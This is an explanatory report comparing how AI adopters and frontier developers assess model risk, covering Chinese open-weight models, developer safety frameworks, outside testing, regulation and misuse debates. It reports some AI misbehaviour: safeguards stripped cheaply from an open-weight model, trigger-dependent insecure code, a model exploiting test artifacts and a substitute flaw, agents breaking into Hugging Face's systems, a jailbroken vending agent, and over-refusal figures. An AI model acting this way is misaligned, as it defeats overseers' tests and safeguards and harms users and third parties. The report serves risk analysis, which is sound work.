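When the inquiry began, the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* quoted Andrew Garbarino, one of the two chairmen, warning of "exposed data, compromised systems, and long-term dependence". These dangers need different remedies. Self-hosting largely addresses data exposure, and the committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. The adopter still has to check that no other part of the system sends data out.

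#### Safeguards

Self-hosting does not strengthen a model's safeguards. The chairmen cite the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Bot Mutiny reports that the model's refusal rate fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6% after changes that cost an estimated $4,400.

This is a serious danger to the public but a weaker argument against a company adopting the model, because a criminal can download the weights whether or not Airbnb uses them. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China describe attacks in September and October on several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. Banning DeepSeek inside those banks would not have stopped an outsider from using it against them.

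The adopter's own engineers could also remove the safeguards, but that is true of any open-weight model, so switching to an American one would not help.

#### Hidden behaviour

In their April letter to Airbnb, the chairmen wrote that American firms were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state" (House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026)). Their report offers narrower evidence, citing independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Insecure code is dangerous whatever the cause, but this finding alone doesn't show that a developer intended the effect, since it could be a side effect of training a model to avoid those topics.

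This behaviour is in the model's weights, so it remains when an adopter runs the model on its own servers. Ordinary tests will miss it unless they happen to include the trigger. An adopter can give the model pairs of tasks that differ only in a sensitive name or place, and compare the results. The adopter can also limit the damage from triggers it hasn't thought of. The bank's $50 limit works whether a fraudster, a hidden instruction or the model's own training causes a wrongful refund. A software company can scan all code for flaws, whether a person or a model wrote it.

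#### Dependence

The chairmen compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was affordable. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen warn that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

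The comparison only partly fits the companies' experience. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer stops releasing new models, although the adopter may have to find and fix new weaknesses itself.

Closed models create dependence too. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a company that needed six months to replace the model would have been about four months short. Before approving either kind of model, an adopter can estimate how long a replacement would take and keep a tested alternative ready if that is longer than the notice it is likely to get.

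Models are harder to deal with than network equipment in one respect, because buyers may not know they have one. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model it sells under its own name, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. The chairmen therefore propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from.

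Another recommendation is to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. If adopted, such a rule could apply to a bank. A bank considering an open-weight model from China would therefore have to consider the cost of replacing it at short notice, even if the model had passed every test.

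## What do developers' published frameworks measure?

The bank's preferred model came with a system card. Before publishing a card, the largest developers test the model under their own framework, which states what dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. These frameworks cover a few extreme harms, such as a biological attack, so the bank would find almost nothing in them about refund fraud.

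The frameworks have different names, but most describe the same process:

1. The developer names the severe harms it is worried about.
2. It sets capability thresholds for each of those harms.
3. It tests new models to find out whether they have reached a threshold.
4. If a model has, the developer strengthens its safeguards against misuse and its protection of the model's parameters against theft.
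5. Senior staff decide whether the safeguards are good enough for release.
6. The developer reviews its decisions, and the framework itself, as models and attacks change.

### Which harms and abilities count

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it meets five criteria. The ability must be measurable, and it must plausibly lead to harm. That harm must be severe, immediate or impossible to remedy, and new, meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools available in 2021.

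Three areas meet these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. An earlier version of the framework also covered persuasion, but OpenAI removed it because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The company now deals with persuasion through its usage rules. The framework may therefore omit an ability that matters a great deal to an adopter.

Each area has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing means, and "Critical" if it could open up an unprecedented way of causing such harm. In biology, for example, a High model meaningfully helps novices create a known threat, while a Critical model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or can carry out the whole process through laboratory equipment without human intervention.

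Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage important work, and one concerns AI that automates research. A model reaches the first weapons threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The second covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few specialists in the world with the necessary skill.

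None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, while two of OpenAI's are. Anthropic handles some harms outside these thresholds through its usage policy, so it may still address hacking there. But an adopter can't assume that the same hacking ability would trigger the same response at both companies.

Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its thresholds cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research and, unlike OpenAI's, harmful manipulation of people. Google DeepMind also sets earlier alert thresholds to give itself time to prepare before a model reaches the main ones.

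Amazon develops its own models and also sells access to other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Its Frontier Model Safety Framework, published in February 2025, covers only the frontier models that Amazon develops. An insurer that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud should therefore read Anthropic's framework instead.

| Framework | Version | One misuse threshold | What crossing it triggers |
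|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, effective 8 July 2026 | The model significantly helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Filters, vetted access, continual searches for jailbreaks, and security controls |
| OpenAI | 2, dated 15 April 2025 | High in cybersecurity: the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Safeguards against misuse before release, and security controls during development |
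| Google DeepMind | 3, September 2025 | The model gives enough extra help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe additional harm | A written argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable, which a governance body reviews before release |
| Amazon | February 2025 | The model lets a non-expert reliably produce and use a weapon of mass destruction | No release without appropriate safeguards |

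In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September the company still used version 2's thresholds to rate its new models.

### How firm the commitments are

At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. At the High level, development can continue, but the company must show before release that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can argue that the model resists jailbreaks, that monitoring will catch misusers before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access.

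OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes a weaker promise than it used to. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 2.2 (Anthropic, 2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026), released on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone.

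Anthropic's own plans differ considerably in some places from what it thinks the industry needs. For models that could help create new biological weapons, it thinks the industry would probably need security at about the level that RAND, a research organisation, calls SL4, which is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses, and to share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers.

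Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained.

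This argument has some force, but any developer can use it, and each may think it is the careful one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried to limit that danger. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that others pose the same risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve the risk report. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened and find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Under both policies, the company that would benefit still makes the judgement about its competitors.

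### One threshold from test to release

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

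On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, and the company released the model two days later.

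#### The tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on several tests. The last two in the table come from Irregular, an outside security company.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
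| Sandbox Bench | Break through software of the kind used to contain programs | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attacks, at least once each | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, the browser test described earlier, but OpenAI warned that the model may have learned about some of the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

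The company's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system, without giving it any ideas. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular's results were less clear. Astra solved more than twice as many FrontierCyber challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents in its tests, while Irregular kept it off the public internet. A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have relied on Irregular's findings, so OpenAI used its judgement in choosing the more cautious rating.

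#### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after agents running a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI held back some larger training runs, meant for future versions of Astra, for longer. It restarted the main one on 28 August after putting new requirements in place.

OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard, and version 2 contains no such standard. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting the document in mid-August. The company may have settled the standard internally, since its leadership reviewed a confidential report on Astra's safeguards and judged them sufficient, but outsiders can't check this against the published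 text.

#### The safeguards

For Astra's release, OpenAI combined trained refusals with several other safeguards. A quick classifier picks out conversations about hacking or biology, and a second model reads those conversations and blocks dangerous answers. Other software monitors the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. The model responds more cautiously to accounts that look risky, and OpenAI may suspend them.

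OpenAI tested Astra's refusals without the other layers of protection. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber requests in a set of prompts that attacking models had written to jailbreak earlier versions, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also ran its own searches, found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits, and added protections against them.

Vetted security staff can get wider access to Astra through the Daybreak Blue programme. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real, with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. An adopter that joins the programme therefore gets a much stronger hacking tool than one with ordinary access. It should write separate misuse scenarios for a dishonest employee with the wider access, or a thief who takes over an account that has it.

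The insurer's programmers could also lose a safeguard by choosing the wrong API. OpenAI has a separate monitor that looks for agents acting outside their user's instructions, for example by sending out sensitive data. It does not cover Astra in one of OpenAI's older APIs, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through the newer API, the monitor can send an alert but can't stop the agent.

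#### Biological safeguards at Anthropic

Anthropic's biological safeguards can also change what customers receive. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached the first weapons threshold but not the second. It gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1 and kept biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, the general release.

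Anthropic said that its safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to an older model, Opus 5. Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research. A drug company that chose Fable 5 for its biology test scores would have got a weaker model for much of its work.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Developers run most of these tests themselves, so outside evaluators are an important check. For Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, a version of the model without the usual refusals. Four private companies searched for jailbreaks. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

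SecureBio also measured how often the safeguards blocked harmless requests. Astra blocked 4.7% of them, up from 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 82.9% of the biological requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2%. An adopter in medicine or agriculture would need both figures.

OpenAI summarises these results for the public in its system card. Under its framework, OpenAI commits to outside tests of a model's abilities only when it considers them warranted and they are available and feasible. OpenAI may also shorten or redact what it publishes to protect safety or intellectual property.

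Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are more detailed. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a reviewer may receive a version with almost nothing removed. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They may publish their views, including criticisms of Anthropic's conduct during the review, but not confidential information such as a model's size or design.

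Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits important information. Reaching a weapons threshold does not by itself require a review. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

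About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, this check could show that the company did everything it promised without showing whether its models are safe.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

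Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" from the best score any company achieved on each criterion. For example, if one company scored 80% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria, and another scored 0% and 80%, each would average 40% but the ceiling would be 80%.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
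| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would therefore score three times the median. The gap is largest in governance, perhaps because companies can borrow those practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still new.

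Stelling and colleagues found several common weaknesses. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Most wrote almost nothing about how they would discover new kinds of risk. For important steps such as pausing development, companies often wrote only that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate". Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

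The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company might do more or less than its document promises. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. Their standard is also demanding, since it comes from an earlier proposal that SaferAI's own staff helped write and compares a young industry with ones that have had decades of practice. The low totals are therefore less informative than the differences between companies on particular criteria.

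Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic has replaced the policy that earned 34%, and its change log lists three further versions by the end of May (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy adds regular risk reports and rules for outside review, which might raise its governance score, but its weaker commitment to pause might lower its score for treating risks. OpenAI's version 2 was still current when the study came out, but the rewrite will make that score obsolete too.

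### The case for judgement

One reason developers leave room for judgement is that tests quickly become too easy for their models. OpenAI retired two of the tests it had used for the High cyber threshold for this reason. If its framework had tied the Critical threshold to a score on ExploitBench, memorised flaws could have determined whether a model reached it.

A test can also fail unexpectedly. OpenAI used to ask models to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. It did not tell them how many would bind, but some early versions of a model worked this out from a label in the test software that included "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

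Choosing a threshold is also difficult. In one of OpenAI's new tests for the Critical biological threshold, a model predicts how changes to a human protein will affect its function. OpenAI set a preliminary threshold of 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI describes the task as only a proxy for dangerous design work, so a score above 0.60 would not necessarily mean that a model could create a new disease.

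Anthropic learned a similar lesson from the first year of its policy. It ran one set of tests three days late so that its staff could improve the methods, which technically broke the rules but gave better results. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and a better process for tracking compliance. It now says that it can't specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and asks for a strong written argument instead. Anthropic admits that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument, and thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge the arguments.

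These are good reasons to keep the tests flexible, but weaker reasons to be vague about who can stop a release, whether an auditor will check the decision, or what the company must publish afterwards, because none of that depends on unsettled science. The wide gap in governance scores suggests that many companies could already be more specific about these points.

### What the law requires

Frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary for the largest developers. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it describes as posing a "systemic risk". Stelling and colleagues explain that these developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

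The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. They must also send the AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers before releasing it in the EU. The public may see only summaries of these reports, so an adopter can't count on reading the full versions.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks when they use models internally, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, which is "thousands of people".

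A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. The penalty may also encourage vague promises, because a company that says it "may consider" a pause is harder to fine than one that says it will pause.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Under all three sets of rules, developers still choose their own capability thresholds.

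Some companies now keep a separate document for legal purposes. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary policy. An adopter that wants to know which promises a regulator could enforce should read the legal document as well as the better-known one.

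US federal review of AI models before release is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a review of frontier models' cyber abilities. The government can influence a release even without the power to block it. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' abilities. At their request, it first released the models to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Other customers had to wait for the wider release, so an adopter should not plan around a developer's expected launch date.

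## How do the two kinds of framework compare?

An insurer assessing a model needs to know what could go wrong when the model reads claim files and sends email, while the laboratory that trained it needs to know whether anyone could use it to cause a disaster. Their assessments can therefore have almost no questions in common.

| Point of comparison | Adopter frameworks | Developer frameworks |
|---|---|---|
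| Subject | A proposed use of a system | A model and the safeguards around its release |
| Whose harm counts | The adopter, its customers and the people its decisions affect | The public at large |
| How severe it must be | Any level, starting with a "limited" effect under FIPS 199 | Mass casualties, enormous economic damage or a comparable catastrophe |
| Which misusers | Often nobody in particular, but sometimes staff, customers and outside attackers | Novices with basic training, expert teams, hackers, and thieves who want the model's parameters |
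| Data | A main factor in the rating | Customers' data plays no part in the thresholds, and the security rules mainly protect the model's parameters |
| Evidence | Questionnaires, suppliers' documents and sometimes tests of the whole system | Tests of the model's abilities, attacks on its safeguards and written arguments |
| Who decides | The adopter's managers, security officers or senior officials | The developer's executives, usually after an internal review |
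| What reopens the decision | A new model, tool, data source or owner, an incident, or a set date | A large gain in ability, a new kind of release, or signs that a safeguard is failing |
| What the public sees | Usually nothing, though Canadian departments must publish their results | The framework itself, and system cards or risk reports with some details removed |

A release with few users can get a low risk rating from the developer and a high one from the organisation adopting the model. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), a small or private release may pose substantially less risk than a large public one. The developer can reasonably treat a trial of a new model at one hospital as a small release, but that trial may expose every patient's records.

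Google also considers whether other companies already offer a model with the same ability and weaker safeguards. If they do, its own release adds less risk. A bank can't use this argument about its customers' records, because a leak harms customers just as much even if a rival's model would have leaked the same details.

Adopters' forms are often more exact than developers' frameworks about who takes responsibility. California's form requires signatures from named officers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on each risk report. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new governance section is thin, and the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

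### Harms below the developers' thresholds

Most fraud, harassment and leaks of a customer's data fall below the capability thresholds in developers' policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies and defines these thresholds as the points at which a model's ability would pose severe risk. Anthropic's policy, for example, covers risks such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

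OpenAI counts economic damage only when it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Five million false insurance claims of $40,000 each would cause $200 billion of damage. Even that might not qualify, because OpenAI also requires the harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy, and fraud on this scale would probably build up slowly enough for insurers to respond.

One partial exception is Google's April update, which added a lower tier, called "tracked capability levels", for significant risks that fall short of severe. So far the tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that might undermine human control. Google may add other risks later, but the tier doesn't yet help an adopter worried about fraud.

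Google also has an exploratory threshold for models that can manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for legal purposes, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation too, although the company's main framework leaves persuasion out. A model that reached such a threshold might be very good at persuading a pensioner to transfer money to a scammer. But Google's threshold depends on harm at a severe scale, so a model could be effective at fraud without reaching it.

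The cyber thresholds are the most useful to an ordinary adopter. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", a description that fits many insurers and banks. OpenAI is concerned about the total damage from many such attacks, but any one of them could hit the adopter.

Developers deal with smaller harms in other ways. OpenAI says its wider safety measures address many risks below its threshold for severe harm, and Anthropic refers to its Usage Policy. Such rules limit what customers may do. They don't normally specify how well a model must resist fraudulent use before release, so the adopter has to set its own standard.

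Some harms can get little attention under either kind of framework. Suppose a policyholder uses the insurer's chatbot to write threatening letters to a neighbour. The insurer's framework may give this little attention because the neighbour isn't a customer, no data leaks and the insurer loses no money. The harm is also far too small to meet the developer's thresholds. The insurer can close this gap by including at least one misuse scenario in which the victim has no relationship with the insurer.

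### Dangers that adopters' forms leave out

Few adopter forms include a question on whether a model could help someone build a weapon. None of the five domains in FS-ISAC's *Generative AI Vendor Evaluation & Qualitative Risk Assessment* covers weapons. California bases its risk level on data and use, and Canada has a single yes-or-no question about malicious exploitation. TrustX ARC scores what an agent can access and do, but not its knowledge.

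FS-ISAC covers criminals' use of AI in a separate paper, *Combating Threats and Reducing Risks Posed by AI* (2024). The paper has headings on phishing, malicious code, deepfakes and the discovery of software flaws, but none on biological or chemical weapons.

Two of the documents described earlier are exceptions. The draft AI 800-1 guidelines cover weapons and recommend that deployers address the misuse risks of their own deployments. AIUC-1, the certificate for agents, requires guardrails against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, so a buyer that insists on it indirectly raises the subject of weapons misuse.

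The omission is reasonable for most organisations. A bank clerk who wants to make a poison can use a public AI app at home, so the bank adds almost no danger by buying a model. Banks also rarely employ virologists who could judge a model's answers. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, recommends that policymakers make deployers responsible for the risks of particular uses, not for systemic risks.

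But an organisation can add to the danger if it gives staff a version with fewer restrictions than the public one, or hosts an open-weight model that nobody monitors. A laboratory also has equipment that staff could use to turn a model's advice into a product. An adopter could catch these cases by also asking whether the system will give anyone a dangerous ability that they couldn't get from a public app. If so, the adopter should read the developer's results for that ability.

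EU law divides the work in a similar way. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) found that the AI Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, whereas the EU's code of practice requires extensive precautions from developers of general-purpose models. They also argue that agents widen the information gaps between developers, suppliers and adopters, and that responsibility spread over so many parties is hard to enforce. A division in which developers handle weapons and adopters handle everyday uses works only if each side gets the information it needs from the other.

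### Which developer findings carry over

A developer's system card describes a model under particular conditions, and an adopter may change several of them.

| Developer's finding | On the developer's own service | On another host or the adopter's servers |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a dangerous ability | True of the model, though filters may block some of it | True, and perhaps with nothing to block it |
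| The model refuses harmful requests | Carries over unless the adopter tunes the model | Carries over to an exact copy, but may weaken after tuning |
| Filters and monitoring catch misuse | Carries over if the adopter's product and settings include them | Does not carry over, so the new host needs its own |
| The model resists agent hijacking | A rough guide, because the adopter's tools and instructions differ | The same |

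Of a developer's findings, those about a model's abilities carry over best to an adopter. OpenAI tests for dangerous abilities with a version of the model that almost never refuses, the most capable settings and the best available supporting software. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people may later find better ways to use the model. If the model performs a dangerous task in these tests, an adopter should assume that any copy can do it. If the model fails, the adopter can be less sure that its own copy would fail too, since adding a specialist tool might make the task possible.

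Piorkowski and colleagues similarly argue that a model's own risks carry over from one use to the next, although tuning, guardrails and a new use can make them more or less relevant. They suggest that prompt attacks matter less when an organisation uses a model internally and controls who may use it. This applies to attacks by users, but not to agent hijacking.

#### Fine-tuning and changes of host

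Findings about safeguards are more easily invalidated. Google acknowledges that anyone who can modify a model's parameters may be able to remove the safeguards trained into it or deployed with it.

OpenAI's 2025 retraining study and the changes made to Zhipu's model for $4,400 show how much protection an open-weight model can lose, but not how much it would lose if an insurer tuned it on old claims. The insurer can measure that by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after tuning. Suppose the original model refuses 285 of 300 requests and the tuned one refuses 270. The refusal rate falls from 95% to 90%, which doubles the number of harmful requests the model doesn't refuse, from 15 to 30.

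When OpenAI starts to let customers fine-tune a model, releases its parameters or adds important features, it reassesses the model if the existing assessment no longer fits. The reassessment covers the new way of offering the model and can't establish how well one customer's tuned version will refuse harmful requests, so an adopter has to test the model again after tuning it.

#### New users and tools

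The same system can also behave differently with different users. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small vending machine business. In the first trial, staff persuaded the agent to give steep discounts, and it sold metal cubes below cost. Anthropic then improved the model and the oversight, which included a second agent as "CEO", and the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. But at The Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

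This is one anecdote, and the losses were small. But an adopter's customers may try approaches that the developer's staff didn't, so good results in the developer's offices are no substitute for a pilot.

Tools create harms that a test of the model alone can't reveal. A model that only drafts text cannot pay a false claim, even if a fraudster misleads it. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of developers of agent products, found that they needed security measures specifically for the data and tools their agents used. To reduce risk, they often had to limit the features that made the product an agent, such as its autonomy. They also lacked mature methods for assessing the risks. An adopter that connects a model to its payment system takes on this work itself, since the model's developer can't do it in advance in a system card.

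### The argument over where to judge misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) doubt that a developer can judge misuse from a model at all. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that whether an output is dangerous usually depends on what someone does with it. A model receives a request without the purpose behind it, so if an honest request and a malicious one look the same, it can only help with both or refuse both. They conclude that the main defences should be at the places where attackers use a model's output.

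They accept a few exceptions, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful however they are used. They first included sexual images made without a person's consent, but changed their minds because a model can't detect whether the person consented. Even so, they think it can be worthwhile for developers to make models refuse all requests for nude images, because this blocks far less honest work than refusing to write any emails.

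Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. Working out which is best takes care, and a general rule against either is unhelpful.

One reason to judge some misuse before a model reaches any adopter is that some abilities are dangerous in almost any setting. Developers assume this when they set thresholds for weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected that most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to rule out helping one.

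Events have partly supported Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since Anthropic's safeguards made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. But Anthropic judged the safeguards worth this drawback, and it has since given vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1. Through vetting, the developer learns who is asking, which is some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor said a model lacks.

The other reason is that a single adopter can't see misuse spread across many adopters. If a criminal divides 1,000 requests evenly among 100 companies' chatbots, each company sees only ten, while a provider that hosts the model for all of them could see the whole pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, noting that a provider can review hundreds of past requests from one account, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives.

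They want every host of an open or closed model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. An insurer that ran an open-weight model on its own servers would count as a host, so it would have to monitor for misuse itself.

#### Phishing emails

A phishing email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the email itself can be entirely ordinary, such as a reminder about a deadline. The harm is in the web page or file, and the model that writes the email has no access to either.

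Refusal is even less practical because phishing requests are rare. Suppose one email request in 10,000 were for phishing, and a model could somehow recognise 90% of those while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would refuse 90 from criminals and 9,999 from honest users.

The adopter has more information. If an employee uses the insurer's drafting aid to write messages asking customers for their bank details, the insurer can check whether any link in them leads to its own website and whether the employee has a reason to contact those people. The recipients' email filters can block known harmful addresses, whether a person or a model wrote the message. For phishing text, therefore, Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument.

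Their example assumes that the model only writes the email. An agent that also copies a bank's login page, collects the passwords and sends the messages has the malicious steps in its context. Its developer can reasonably train it to refuse the whole job, and the provider can look for accounts that keep requesting such work.

#### Exploit development

An exploit is closer to being dangerous in itself, since anyone with working code for an unpatched flaw can use it to break in. But security teams also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and test their repairs. Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that people raised similar fears about earlier security tools such as Metasploit, a collection of exploits for testing systems, and that those who said the tools would benefit defenders were right each time. Discussing the limited release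 of Anthropic's Mythos model, the law and policy journal Just Security similarly argued that defenders can use AI to find and patch flaws almost as readily as attackers can use it for hacking.

Honest purpose therefore matters here too. But malicious requests probably make up a larger share than they do with email, so a smaller share of the refusals would fall on honest users. If one exploit request in ten were malicious, a model with the same error rates as before would refuse 90 requests from attackers and 9 from honest users out of every 1,000. In practice it would make more mistakes, because an honest tester and an attacker may use the same words. A model may also refuse openly malicious requests but still build exploits when the user doesn't mention a purpose, as CAISI found with GLM-5.2.

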